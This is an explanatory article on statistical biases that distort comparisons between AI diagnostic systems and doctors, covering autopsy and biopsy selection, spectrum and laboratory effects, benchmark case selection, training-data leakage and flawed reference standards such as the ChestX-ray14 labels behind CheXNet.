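Doctors seem bad at predicting which autopsies will reveal an important missed diagnosis, which is evidence against a strong selection effect. Shojania, Burton and colleagues, in *Overestimation of clinical diagnostic performance caused by low necropsy rates*, cite several prospective studies in which clinicians had little or no ability to do this. They also compare three intensive care units with autopsy rates from 8% to 93% and find only a modest difference in missed diagnoses. The table adds a 14-year series from *Factors associated with misdiagnosis*, a series from a Belgian unit in *Comparison of antemortem clinical diagnosis and post-mortem findings in intensive care unit*, and the 2002 series from the Swiss teaching hospital.

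| Series | Share of deaths autopsied | Autopsies with a major or important missed diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| British intensive care unit | 8% | 39% |
| 14-year series | 14% | 30% |
| French intensive care unit | 53% | 32% |
| Belgian intensive care unit, 3-year series | 53% | 10% |
| Swiss teaching hospital | 54% | 7% |
| Belgian intensive care unit, older study | 93% | 26% |

Three hospitals with nearly the same autopsy rate reported error rates of 7%, 10% and 32%. Differences in patients, definitions and diagnostic skill evidently matter at least as much as the autopsy rate. This also weakens the projection to 8%, since hospitals that autopsy nearly everyone may differ from the rest in ways the regression did not capture; for example, they might be better at diagnosis.

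But doctors can be poor at predicting which autopsies will find surprises and still bias the error rate badly. In the example of 1,000 deaths, 38 of the 50 autopsies that doctors requested found no major error, and they requested no autopsy for 68 of the 80 patients who had a major error. These doctors would probably do poorly in a study of their predictions, yet their choices tripled the apparent error rate, from 8% to 24%. The 24% would be the true rate only if doctors had no ability to predict errors and families' decisions were also unrelated to error. Families usually have to consent to an autopsy, and the National Academies found no systematic data on how often they refuse.

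Shojania estimates that at least 8%, and possibly as many as 22.8%, of US hospital deaths involve a major error, based on slightly earlier estimates from the same research. This wide range fairly reflects what the autopsies show.

### The dead are not all patients

Even an exact error rate for patients who die would not give the error rate for all patients. Suppose a hospital admits 10,000 patients, 200 of them die, and 16 of the 200 (8%) had a major error. The hospital's overall rate would be 8% if doctors also made major errors in 8% of the survivors, but only about 1.1% if they made them in 1% of the survivors. Autopsies would find the same 8% in both cases. Patients whose doctors get the diagnosis right are presumably more likely to survive, so the error rate will tend to be higher among patients who die than among all patients.

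Pathologists also make mistakes, and few researchers have measured how often. When real errors are uncommon, even a small rate of false findings can noticeably inflate the measured error rate. If pathologists examined all 1,000 of the deaths above, found all 80 major errors and wrongly reported one in 2% of the other 920, they would report about 98, for an error rate of 9.8% instead of 8%. Some missed diagnoses may also not be errors. Shojania and colleagues called them errors in their 2003 review, but in their later paper on low necropsy rates they write of "discrepancies", as the Swiss emergency researchers do, because they do not know how many of the missed diagnoses doctors could have made.

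### Verification bias

Error rates based on autopsies are subject to verification bias, which occurs when researchers check the true diagnosis only in some cases, and which cases they check depends on the original diagnosis or on doubt about it. This bias can make doctors look more or less accurate than they are.

Shojania and colleagues use aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, to show how the autopsy rate affects estimates of sensitivity. In one hospital series, doctors diagnosed 77 cases during life and pathologists found another six at autopsy, which gives a sensitivity of 77/83, or 93%. But the hospital autopsied only 14% of its dead. If the other deaths contained missed cases at the same rate, there were 6/0.14, or about 43, missed cases in total, and sensitivity was only 64%. That overcorrects, since doctors probably chose some deaths for autopsy because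 they looked suspicious. The researchers therefore multiplied the 43 by 10/26, because the model's error rate is 10% when every death is autopsied and 26% when only 14% are. This leaves about 16 missed cases and a sensitivity of 82%.

A low autopsy rate can exaggerate the share of autopsies that show an error, because doctors choose doubtful cases for autopsy. It can also leave missed diagnoses out of the count of patients who had the disease, because most patients who die have no autopsy.

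The statistician Colin Begg and the physician Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It applies when researchers know everyone's test result but the true diagnosis for only some. Suppose 1,000 people take a test, and researchers check all 100 who test positive but only 90 of the 900 who test negative.

| | Checked, diseased | Checked, healthy | Not checked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
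| Test positive | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| Test negative | 2 | 88 | 810 | 900 |

Counting only the people they checked, the researchers would report a sensitivity of 60/62, or 97%. The correction takes the disease rate among the checked negatives, 2/90, and applies it to all 900. That gives 20 missed cases instead of 2, and a sensitivity of 60/80, or 75%. Specificity moves the other way. It appears to be 88/128, or 69%, but after correction it is 880/920, or 96%. As a formula, where "positive" and "negative" stand for the share of all people with each result:

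sensitivity = positive × disease rate in positives / (positive × disease rate in positives + negative × disease rate in negatives)

The correction assumes that the 90 negatives are typical of the 900, or that they differ only in ways the researchers recorded and can adjust for. If doctors picked those 90 because they had worrying symptoms, the other 810 probably contain fewer than 18 diseased people, and the sensitivity estimate of 75% is too low. The estimate is also imprecise. Two cases among 90 people are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 0.3% to 7.8%, so sensitivity could be anywhere from about 46% to 96%. Only checking more of the negatives can narrow that range.

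The same method could work for autopsies if doctors recorded how sure they were of the diagnosis at every death, and the hospital then autopsied a random sample of both the diagnoses they were sure of and the ones they doubted. The National Academies proposed a simpler plan, under which a few highly qualified health systems would autopsy a representative sample of patients who die.

### AI test sets made of biopsies

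Developers of AI for cancer diagnosis often want test cases with a biopsy result, because a biopsy is much stronger evidence than a doctor's opinion. But doctors usually order a biopsy only when something looks suspicious. A test set limited to biopsy-proven cases therefore leaves out the cancers that doctors dismissed and nearly all the healthy people they correctly reassured.

For the same 1,000 people, the "test" is now a doctor's judgment. Doctors suspect cancer in 100 people and biopsy all of them, and 60 have it. They clear the other 900, of whom 20 have cancer. In this example, an AI would flag 54 of the 60 cancers that doctors caught and 12 of the 20 they missed. It would also flag 20 of the 40 healthy people the doctors biopsied and 88 of the 880 they cleared.

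| | Sensitivity, 100 biopsied people | Specificity, 100 biopsied people | Sensitivity, all 1,000 | Specificity, all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 100% | 0% | 75% | 96% |
| AI | 90% | 50% | 83% | 88% |

On the biopsied cases, the AI misses more cancers than the doctors and raises fewer false alarms, but in the whole population the reverse is true. The doctors' 100% and 0% on the biopsied cases don't reflect skill, because a case could enter the test set only if a doctor had flagged it.

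Recruiting new doctors to read the 100 cases removes this automatic result but not the bias. Every case in the set, cancerous or healthy, once looked suspicious to a doctor. Other doctors will probably catch most of the cancers but also mistake too many of the healthy cases for cancer, so the new human baseline will tend to have too high a sensitivity and too low a specificity. The bias will not shift an AI's scores by the same amount if the AI makes different kinds of mistakes.

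Researchers cannot biopsy hundreds of people who seem healthy, but they can follow a random sample of them until most missed cancers show up, then weight that sample as in the correction above. To learn only whether the AI finds more cancers than doctors do, researchers can have both assess every patient, then biopsy everyone flagged by either. In this example, that means 200 biopsies instead of 100. The doctors would find 60 cancers and raise 40 false alarms, while the AI would find 66 cancers, or 10% more, and raise 108 false alarms. Both would miss the remaining eight cancers, which would lower their sensitivities in the same proportion and leave the 10% difference unchanged.

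## Choosing the cases

The mix of cases in a test set can determine whether the AI or the experts score higher, even when every case has a reliable answer and both sides see the same cases. A test set made up of biopsied patients is one example of this problem.

Suppose experts correctly diagnose 90% of routine cases but only 30% of hard ones, while an AI correctly diagnoses 80% of routine cases and 70% of hard ones. A researcher gives both a test in which 80% of the cases are hard, but only 5% of cases are hard in the clinic where they would work.

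| | Routine cases | Hard cases | Test, 80% hard | Clinic, 5% hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 90% | 30% | 42% | 87% |
| AI | 80% | 70% | 72% | 79.5% |

The AI beats the experts by 30 points on the test but would lose to them by 7.5 points in the clinic. They would tie if 20% of cases were hard, because the experts' 10-point lead on each of four routine cases would cancel the AI's 40-point lead on one hard case.

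### Reweighting to a target population

The last column of the table comes from reweighting, which estimates how each side would do on a different mix of cases. The researcher first names a target population, such as everyone who visits a particular kind of clinic, and divides its cases into groups called strata. They then measure accuracy in each stratum, multiply it by that stratum's share of the target population, and add up the results:

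accuracy in the target population = sum of (share of stratum × accuracy in stratum)

If 95% of the cases in the clinic are easy and 5% are hard, and experts get 90% of the easy cases and 30% of the hard ones right, their overall accuracy there is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 30%, or 87%. The researcher has to define the strata without looking at the experts' or the AI's answers, for example by disease, severity or age. If "hard" just means "the experts got it wrong", the experts will score zero on the hard cases however good they are.

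Reweighting cannot make up for a stratum with no cases. If every patient in a test set has the disease, its results cannot be used to measure how often the experts or the AI raise false alarms about healthy people. Reweighting those results to match a clinic where 90% of patients are healthy would require giving 90% of the weight to performance that was never measured.

A stratum with very few cases is nearly as bad. Suppose the test above had 100 cases, so only 20 were routine, and the experts got 18 of those right and the AI 16. Reweighting gives those 20 cases 95% of the weight. The experts' estimated lead in the clinic is still 7.5 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −13 to +28 (treating the two sets of answers as independent), so the test can't show whether the experts or the AI would do better there.

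The method also assumes that accuracy within a stratum is the same in the clinic as on the test. This assumption can fail because the patients in the stratum differ between the clinic and the test, or because people work differently when they take a test.

### The spectrum effect

Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, asked why so many diagnostic tests had proved worthless after initial optimism. One reason they gave was that researchers had evaluated them on too narrow a range of sick and healthy people, which can make a test look better than it is. Researchers now call this spectrum bias or the spectrum effect.

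*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains the effect with a hypothetical pregnancy test. At an antenatal clinic, nearly everyone is either definitely pregnant or a friend or relative who very likely is not, so the test does well. It does worse in the wider community, where some women are in the very early stages of pregnancy.

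They also imagine a family doctor who finds two studies of the same test for bacterial infection. One compared infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from its orthopedic clinic, and reported 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. The other tested the general population and reported 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity. If 10% of the doctor's patients with these symptoms have a bacterial infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection based on the first study's figures and a 50% chance based on the second's.

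A test's sensitivity and specificity can vary with how common the disease is, although people often treat them as fixed. In *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues (2013) found that at least one of the two varied significantly with prevalence in eight of 23 meta-analyses. Specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common. Usher-Smith and colleagues put the drop at 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each extra point of prevalence. If that held over the whole range, moving from 1% prevalence to 50% would lower specificity by about 5 to 25 points. Usher-Smith and colleagues expect sensitivity to be higher where a disease is more common, but Leeflang and colleagues found no consistent pattern for it.

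An easy set of cases can also hide a real difference between AI and doctors. Suppose both catch 98% of advanced cancers, but doctors catch 70% of early ones and the AI only 50%. If 90% of the cancers in the test are advanced, the doctors score 95.2% and the AI 93.2%, so the AI would pass a non-inferiority test with a five-point margin. If half the cancers are early, the scores are 84% and 74%, and the AI would fail.

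### The laboratory effect

Screening finds roughly seven cancers per 1,000 women, so a test with 100 cancers and a natural mix of patients would need about 14,000 mammograms. Researchers therefore enrich their test sets by including a far higher proportion of cancers than a clinic would see. The reader study *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, for example, used 129 malignant and 129 benign cases.

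Enrichment may change how people read. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) asked nine experienced radiologists to read an enriched set of mammograms, including some they had already read in the clinic, and compared their answers with the original clinical decisions. In the clinic, the radiologists had performed significantly better on average and differed less from one another. If this is typical, a test set understates how good radiologists are.

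Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, partly disagree. They point out that the radiologists in the 2008 study had computer-aided diagnosis in the clinic but not in the laboratory, which could explain the gap. In their own study, ten expert readers each reread up to 200 mammograms they had read in the clinic, with the same information except when the researchers deliberately withheld the patient's earlier images. When readers had the earlier images, agreement between test and clinic was 0.72 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. A separate group who read the same set twice under identical conditions agreed with themselves at 0.77, so the test was a reasonable guide to clinical reading. Median sensitivity was higher in the test than in the clinic, but the difference was not statistically significant.

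Part of that increase probably comes from how the researchers chose the cases. They aimed to give each reader ten cancers that the reader had caught in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed, which fixed clinical sensitivity at 50% in advance. Some of those misses must have been momentary lapses, which a reader is unlikely to repeat on the same case. When five other experts read one of these sets, their median sensitivity was 70%, but they were not necessarily better than the original reader.

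Better evidence shows that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a laboratory search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed 7% of targets when they appeared half the time, 16% when they appeared 10% of the time and 30% when they appeared 1% of the time. The same paper cites studies in which doctors detected a smaller share of blood clots in the lungs and of wrist fractures when these were less common. An enriched test would then overstate the share of cancers that radiologists catch in ordinary screening.

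It could also overstate their false alarms. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* (Molins, Macià and colleagues, 2008), 28 readers interpreted 200 mammograms, 30 of them with cancer, with a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 64%. AuntMinnie's *Screening mammography sensitivity is improving, study shows* reports almost the same sensitivity in US screening practice in 2004, 83.8%, but a specificity of 91.7%. Among 1,000 healthy women, these specificities would mean 360 false alarms in the test and 83 in practice. The comparison is rough because the readers and patients were different and seven of the 28 readers did not routinely read mammograms.

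The size of the shift may depend on the readers' expertise and what they know about the prevalence. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, both experts and novices adjusted to a change in prevalence only when they got feedback on their answers. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts were more reluctant to report a fracture when fractures were rare, while novices were more willing to. Trainees may therefore be poor substitutes for experts in an enriched test. The researchers in the ultrasound study told their readers that about half the cases were malignant, so that nobody would have to guess the prevalence.

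An image classifier with a fixed threshold does not adjust to the mix of cases, so enrichment can change the human baseline without changing the AI's sensitivity and specificity. Reweighting won't correct for this. A better check is to run the AI on a consecutive series of patients and compare its results with the decisions radiologists made about those patients in ordinary work.

### Cases that one side got wrong

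Medical journals publish puzzle cases, such as the New England Journal of Medicine cases in Microsoft's benchmark, because they challenge doctors. A benchmark built from these cases therefore puts doctors at a disadvantage. Suppose doctors and an AI each diagnose 80% of 1,000 cases correctly and make their mistakes independently. If an editor publishes the 200 cases that the doctors missed, the AI will get 80% of them right, while the doctors who first saw them got none. A new group of doctors will do better than zero, but probably much worse than 80%, since doctors tend to find the same cases difficult. Publishing the 200 cases that the AI missed could make the doctors look superior in the same way.

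Some AI benchmarks choose questions because AI models get them wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Google researchers released in November 2026. The benchmark has 544 prompts that most people should find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The researchers wrote new seed questions and gave each one to five models, four times per model. They kept a question only if at least one model got it wrong at least once and the failure looked absurd for such a capable system.

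This is a fairly weak filter. If each of the five models answers a question correctly 95% of the time, the chance of at least one error in 20 independent tries is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). That helps explain why the best five of the 18 models tested scored 96% to 98% on a single try, even though the test was built from model errors. When a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and four closely related prompts, the same five averaged 85.8%.

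Kelly and colleagues want to find out how reliable models are on easy tasks, and looking for failures is a sensible way to find weak spots. But they discarded the simple questions that all five models got right every time, so their scores don't estimate how often AI fails at simple tasks in general. If people outscored AI on this exam, that would not show that people are more reliable at everyday tasks, just as results on puzzle cases don't show that AI is better at everyday medicine.

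Selecting questions that AI models fail also tends to select questions with wrong answer keys. *Humanity's Last Exam*, an older benchmark of 2,500 specialized academic questions, dropped any question that an AI answered correctly during testing, according to Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam*. If the official answer is wrong, a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, and the question stays in. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions from the exam had incorrect or unphysical reference answers.

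A small error rate among the original questions could produce a figure that high. Suppose 20 of 1,000 draft questions have a wrong answer key, and models always fail those but answer 90% of the other 980 correctly. The filter keeps the 20 bad questions and 98 good ones, so 17% of the final exam is faulty.

Researchers who want difficult cases can avoid much of this by choosing them on criteria that do not depend on the AI's or the experts' answers, such as how rare the disease is or how early in the illness the patient sought help.

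### Consecutive patients and exclusions

The simplest way to get a realistic mix is consecutive sampling, in which researchers include every eligible patient who arrives during a set period. The usual alternative is to collect sick people and healthy people separately. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that this tends to select more clear-cut cases than doctors see in practice, because the researchers do not start with patients whose diagnosis is unknown.

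A complete series of cases can still leave out most of the relevant patients. In *EarlyDx*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from all 154,834 emergency department stays in a large hospital database that ended in admission. The task is to give the diagnoses that someone could reach with the information available at admission. But US emergency departments admit only about one patient in eight, and sending home someone who should have stayed is a dangerous mistake. *EarlyDx* cannot measure that mistake because it includes nobody who was sent home.

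Li and colleagues then removed diagnoses that the early record did not support, such as infections that only a later laboratory culture revealed. An AI model sorted the 242,729 recorded diagnoses and found 32.7% fully supported, 37.0% partly supported and 30.4% unsupported. The main score uses only the fully supported ones. It would be unfair to mark a doctor or an AI wrong for not knowing a result that did not exist yet. But this step left 34,045 admissions (22%) without even a partly supported diagnosis. For those patients, the best answer may have been that nobody could tell yet, and recognizing that is part of a doctor's job.

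Begg and McNeil (1988) list leaving out uninterpretable tests among the biases in studies of radiology. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 scans are blurry. The AI is right on 92% of the clear scans and 50% of the blurry ones, and radiologists are right on 90% and 75%. The AI beats the radiologists by 92% to 90% if the researchers exclude the blurry scans, but loses by 87.8% to 88.5% if they include them. Researchers should therefore set their exclusion rules before they see any answers, and report how many cases they excluded and why.

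### Cases the AI has already seen

Journals usually publish a puzzle case together with its solution, and developers train language models on huge amounts of published text. A model may therefore repeat the published answer instead of working it out, a problem called leakage. A model that solves 60% of new cases will score 68% if a fifth of the test cases were in its training data and it gets all of those right.

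The best protection is to use cases that nobody has published. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions and made only about 20% of them public. Patient records need another precaution, because one patient may visit a hospital many times. When Li and colleagues trained their own model on part of *EarlyDx*, they kept all of each patient's visits in either the training data or the test data. They also checked whether the other models could reproduce text from the database word for word, but a model that can't do this can still have memorized a diagnosis.

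If researchers have to use published cases, they can compare the model's accuracy on cases published before and after its training data ends. Newer cases might be harder, so doctors should read both groups too. If the model's accuracy drops from 75% on the old cases to 60% on the new ones, while the doctors' accuracy drops from 40% to 38%, leakage could account for about 13 points of the model's score on the old cases. The researchers should also ask the doctors whether they recognize any of the cases, since they may have read them in journals.

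### Weighting errors by harm

An accuracy score normally counts all errors equally, but missing a heart attack is much worse than missing a stable chronic illness. *EarlyDx* shows how misleading an unweighted score can be. Its main score combines recall (sensitivity) with precision, the share of listed diagnoses that are correct. A clinician working from the full early record scored 0.31, while the researchers' own trained model scored 0.34 using only demographic details and the patient's main complaint. The clinician lost points for raising possibilities that a careful doctor should consider, listing an average of 2.6 diagnoses per patient when the reference had about 1.4.

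Li and colleagues therefore scored six time-critical conditions separately, including heart attack, stroke and sepsis. The clinician caught 78% of them, with a precision of 44%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 caught 85%, but it raised an alert in 46 of 200 admissions, although only 14 of the 200 had such a condition on record. The model the researchers trained caught 54%, with a precision of 78%. If 7% of admissions have one of these conditions, as in that sample of 200, the results for 1,000 admissions would be roughly as follows.

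| | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 55 | 15 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60 | 10 | 170 |
| Trained model | 38 | 32 | 11 |

Which of the three is best depends on how many false alarms are as bad as one missed emergency. The clinician misses 17 fewer emergencies than the trained model but raises 58 more false alarms, or about 3.4 for each miss avoided. Claude misses five fewer than the clinician but raises 101 more false alarms, or about 20 for each miss avoided. So the trained model is best if a miss is less than about 3.4 times as bad as a false alarm, the clinician is best between 3.4 and 20, and Claude is best above 20.

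For a heart attack, a ratio above 20 seems reasonable to medically cautious readers, but an emergency department that investigated 170 false alarms per 1,000 admissions would have less time for other patients. The ranking is also uncertain because the researchers tested only one clinician, on 1,000 cases, and scored some of the models on smaller samples. Researchers should set the ratio before they see the results, as they would with a non-inferiority margin.

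### Why hard cases are still useful

Hard cases are still useful in a test because easy ones do little to separate strong performers. If one system errs on 1% of routine cases and another on 2%, a test of 200 routine cases will produce about two errors and four, a difference that could easily be luck. If they err on 30% and 50% of hard cases, 200 hard cases will produce about 60 errors and 100, a difference that is very unlikely to be luck.

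Hard cases are also where doctors most need help. In the example at the start, the experts were right for 87% of the clinic's patients and the AI for 79.5%. If the experts handled the routine cases and passed every hard one to the AI, they would be right for 89%. Finding that the AI wins on hard cases is therefore useful, even though the AI would lose to the experts across the whole clinic.

But the experts would have to recognize the hard cases. If they handed over only half of them, the combined accuracy would be 88%. If they also handed over a tenth of the routine cases by mistake, it would be 87.05%, almost the same as their accuracy alone.

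## Deciding what counts as the right answer

After choosing the cases, researchers need a correct answer for each one. Often the only answer available is another doctor's opinion or a fallible test, and mistakes in this reference standard can determine whether the AI or the experts appear better.

### The options, from strongest to weakest

The strongest evidence is usually a tissue sample or a laboratory result. Getting it can require an invasive procedure, so researchers often have it only for suspicious cases, which causes verification bias. It can also be wrong, because a needle may miss the tumor or a test may be done too early. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes a study that checked chest CT scans for COVID-19 against a single PCR test and found a specificity of only 25%. PCR misses some early infections, so some of the apparent false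 alarms were probably real cases.

A biopsy result also depends on the pathologist who interprets the tissue. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) asked 115 US pathologists to read 60 breast biopsies each, from a set of 240, and compared their answers with the consensus of three leading specialists. The pathologists matched the consensus in 75.3% of 6,900 readings, including 96% for invasive cancer and 87% for benign tissue, but only 48% for atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer). The three specialists were unanimous on only 75% of the cases before they met to discuss them. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites figures showing that pathologists who reread their own atypia slides after six months reached the same diagnosis just 53% of the time.

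News coverage suggested that a quarter of breast biopsy diagnoses might be wrong, which angered pathologists. Atypia made up 30% of the test but only 4% to 10% of biopsies in practice. In *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration*, the pathologist David Dabbs also says that a cautious pathologist with only a small sample may call a borderline lesion atypia instead of early cancer. The surgeon will then remove the whole lesion, and the pathologist can examine the rest. A panel that called the same slide early cancer would count this as a mistake. Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence that their panel's diagnoses predict patient outcomes better than the other pathologists' diagnoses do.

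Follow-up could provide that evidence. It needs no extra procedure, but it can take years, and researchers lose touch with some patients. Pavlou and colleagues describe a review of MRI for early multiple sclerosis in which follow-up ranged from seven months to 14 years. Studies with shorter follow-up tended to underestimate specificity, presumably because some patients with correct positive scans had not yet developed clear symptoms and were therefore counted as false positives.

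When no single test settles the diagnosis, researchers often ask a panel of experts to decide from the whole record, without seeing the answers being tested. This takes a lot of specialist time. The three breast specialists read all 240 cases separately and then held four full-day meetings. Panels also vary in quality, and published papers often give too little detail to judge it. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies and found that 83% left out key details of the method. Only 36% explained how they dealt with disagreements. *The LEADING guideline* (Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues, 2025) set out 20 reporting standards for such panels and found that 30 published studies omitted a third of them on average.

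A discharge diagnosis is easy to obtain because it is already in the record, and the doctors who made it had seen the results of the whole hospital stay. But it contains the errors of ordinary care, which researchers often want to measure. If a study used the discharge diagnosis as the right answer and the doctors who made it as the human baseline, those doctors would score 100%.

The weakest source of correct answers is usually the original report on a scan. Software can label 100,000 images cheaply by searching their reports for keywords, but radiologists write reports to answer another doctor's question and don't list everything they can see.

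### When the answer under test helps create the truth

Incorporation bias occurs when the answer being tested helped create the reference standard. Pavlou and colleagues give the example of a study of X-rays and CT scans for detecting faulty brain shunts, which are tubes that drain fluid. The researchers counted a shunt as faulty if neurosurgeons decided to operate on it, but the neurosurgeons had looked at the same scans before deciding.

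The bias can also favor one competitor over another. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* reviews 18 studies of a blood test for serious infection in newborns. In ten of them, the reference standard included the rival test.

Experts have an advantage over an AI if they sit on the panel that decides the right answers. Suppose three experts each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, and their majority vote becomes the reference standard. Each expert will agree with the vote in 84% of cases, because an expert is outvoted only when both others disagree. An equally accurate fourth expert without a vote will agree with it in only 74%. An AI is in the same position as the fourth expert, and it would have to be right about 93% of the time to score 84%.

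In the breast study, the panel members' first readings matched the final consensus in 90.3% of cases, 15 percentage points more than the other pathologists' readings did. Expertise probably explains some of that gap, but some of it arises because the consensus began with the panel members' own readings.

### Shared mistakes

Experts can also benefit from a flawed reference standard that they didn't help create. Suppose the reference is wrong in 10 of 100 yes-or-no cases. An AI that gets every case right will score only 90. Suppose the experts get 85 cases right, and 8 of their 15 mistakes are in cases where the reference is also wrong. They lose 7 points for their other mistakes and 2 points for the cases where they were right and the reference was wrong, so they score 91 and appear to beat the AI.

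For yes-or-no questions, the general formula for 100 cases is:

score = 100 − reference's errors − reader's errors + 2 × shared errors

A shared error appears in both error counts but causes no disagreement, so the formula adds it back twice. Experts outscore a perfect AI whenever the reference shares more than half of their mistakes. This is most likely when the reference comes from similar experts who looked at the same images. If the experts above had shared only two of the reference's mistakes, they would have scored 79.

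The opposite can happen when developers train an AI on labels with the same flaws as the test labels. The AI may learn to reproduce those flaws, which will raise its test score. The last two rows of the table give an example.

| | Truly right | Reference's 10 mistakes shared | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect AI | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Experts with similar training to the reference panel | 85 | 8 | 91 |
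| AI trained on the same flawed labels | 80 | 9 | 88 |
| Experts with mostly independent errors | 90 | 1 | 82 |

The measured gap between an AI and experts can therefore be off by as much as twice the reference's error rate. If the reference is wrong in 10% of cases, the side that shares its errors could in principle appear to lead by up to 20 points, even if both are equally accurate.

An AI is more likely to learn consistent mistakes in its labels than random ones. Random mistakes have no pattern to learn, and training on many examples tends to average them out.

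### The chest X-rays behind CheXNet

One of the best-known early claims that AI had matched radiologists relied on a dataset with many consistent labeling mistakes. ChestX-ray14, released in 2017, contains 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. Software labeled them by searching radiologists' reports for keywords, and according to the documentation, the labels were more than 90% accurate. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), the radiologist Oakden-Rayner checked 50 images for each label using two rules. The lenient rule accepted a label if the image could plausibly show the finding, while the stricter rule was closer to clinical practice.

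| Label | Correct, lenient rule | Correct, stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 90% | 90% |
| Normal | 76% | 62% |
| Enlarged heart | 70% | 52% |
| Pneumonia | 60% | 50% |
| Fibrosis (lung scarring) | 46% | 26% |
| Emphysema | 14% | 10% |

The emphysema labels were so poor because the software confused two conditions. In 86% of the images, the report mentioned subcutaneous emphysema (air under the skin), not the lung disease. The pneumothorax labels look good, but 80% of those patients already had a chest drain, and often the lung no longer looked collapsed. Among patients without a drain, only 60% of the labels were correct. A model could therefore learn to recognize drains, although the patients who most need a diagnosis don't have a drain yet.

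These figures are imprecise because they come from one radiologist, who worked from reduced-quality images without the patients' histories. They also cover only images that had a given label, so they don't measure how many cases the software missed. But the emphysema error is too large to be a difference of opinion.

Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, trained a neural network on this dataset and compared it with earlier AI systems on all 14 findings, using the dataset's labels as the right answers. Their network scored highest on emphysema, the finding with the worst labels. A radiologist who read Oakden-Rayner's 50 "emphysema" images perfectly would have confirmed 7 and appeared to miss the other 43.

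The famous claim that CheXNet exceeded radiologists at detecting pneumonia had a different problem, the lack of an independent right answer to score against. Four radiologists labeled 420 images afresh for the test, so reproducing the old labels did not count in CheXNet's favor. The researchers then scored CheXNet against each of the four radiologists in turn, and each radiologist against the other three and CheXNet. The average F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision, was 0.435 for CheXNet and 0.387 for the radiologists.

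The F1 score between two readers is the same whichever one is treated as the truth, so the published averages show how well the radiologists agreed with one another. The radiologists averaged 0.387, and a quarter of the comparisons behind that figure were with CheXNet, which averaged 0.435. The other three-quarters were between radiologists and must therefore average about 0.37, so CheXNet agreed with the radiologists somewhat more than they agreed with each other. This would be evidence that CheXNet was more accurate if it and the four radiologists made independent errors, but nobody checked whether the patients had pneumonia.

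The result suggests that a model can be better than the labels it was trained on. Oakden-Rayner reports that the dataset's original pneumonia labels scored only 0.288 against the new labels, well below the network trained on the original ones.

Later datasets tried to fix some of these faults. *CheXpert* (2019), with 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford, added an "uncertain" label. It also defined its pneumonia label to cover images that suggest an infection, because pneumonia itself is a clinical diagnosis. Oakden-Rayner suggested keeping large, cheaply labeled datasets for training and building a smaller test set that experts label by looking at the images.

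### Adjudication

A panel can settle disagreements by majority vote or by adjudication, in which the experts discuss each disputed case until they agree. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared the two methods for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 photographs separately and then adjudicated their disagreements.

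Measured against the adjudicated answers, individual specialists had sensitivities between 74% and 82% for moderate or worse disease. Their majority vote reached 88.1%, missing 25 of 210 cases. Voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the voters make, and some errors had consistent causes, such as dust on the camera lens that resembled tiny signs of disease.

If the majority vote had been the reference standard, a system that matched the adjudicated answers perfectly would have had a measured sensitivity of 94.9% and a specificity of 98.5%. The 25 cases that the majority missed would have counted as false alarms, and the ten patients it wrongly flagged would have counted as misses.

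Krause and colleagues' AI had a sensitivity of 97.1% and a specificity of 92.3%, which they judged about on par with individual retina specialists. But those specialists had an advantage because they had helped decide the right answers. Three ophthalmologists who had not helped are a fairer human baseline. Their sensitivities were 75% to 76% and their specificities were 97.5% to 99.1%. The AI caught more disease than they did but raised more false alarms, partly because its developers had set it to be very sensitive.

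Adjudication assumes that discussion brings out the best evidence, and not just the view of the most senior or stubborn person. It also can't correct a mistake that all the experts make, since they never discuss a case on which they agree. The specialists in this study said they had graded more precisely than doctors usually do in practice, so doctors may lose points for following the usual conventions.

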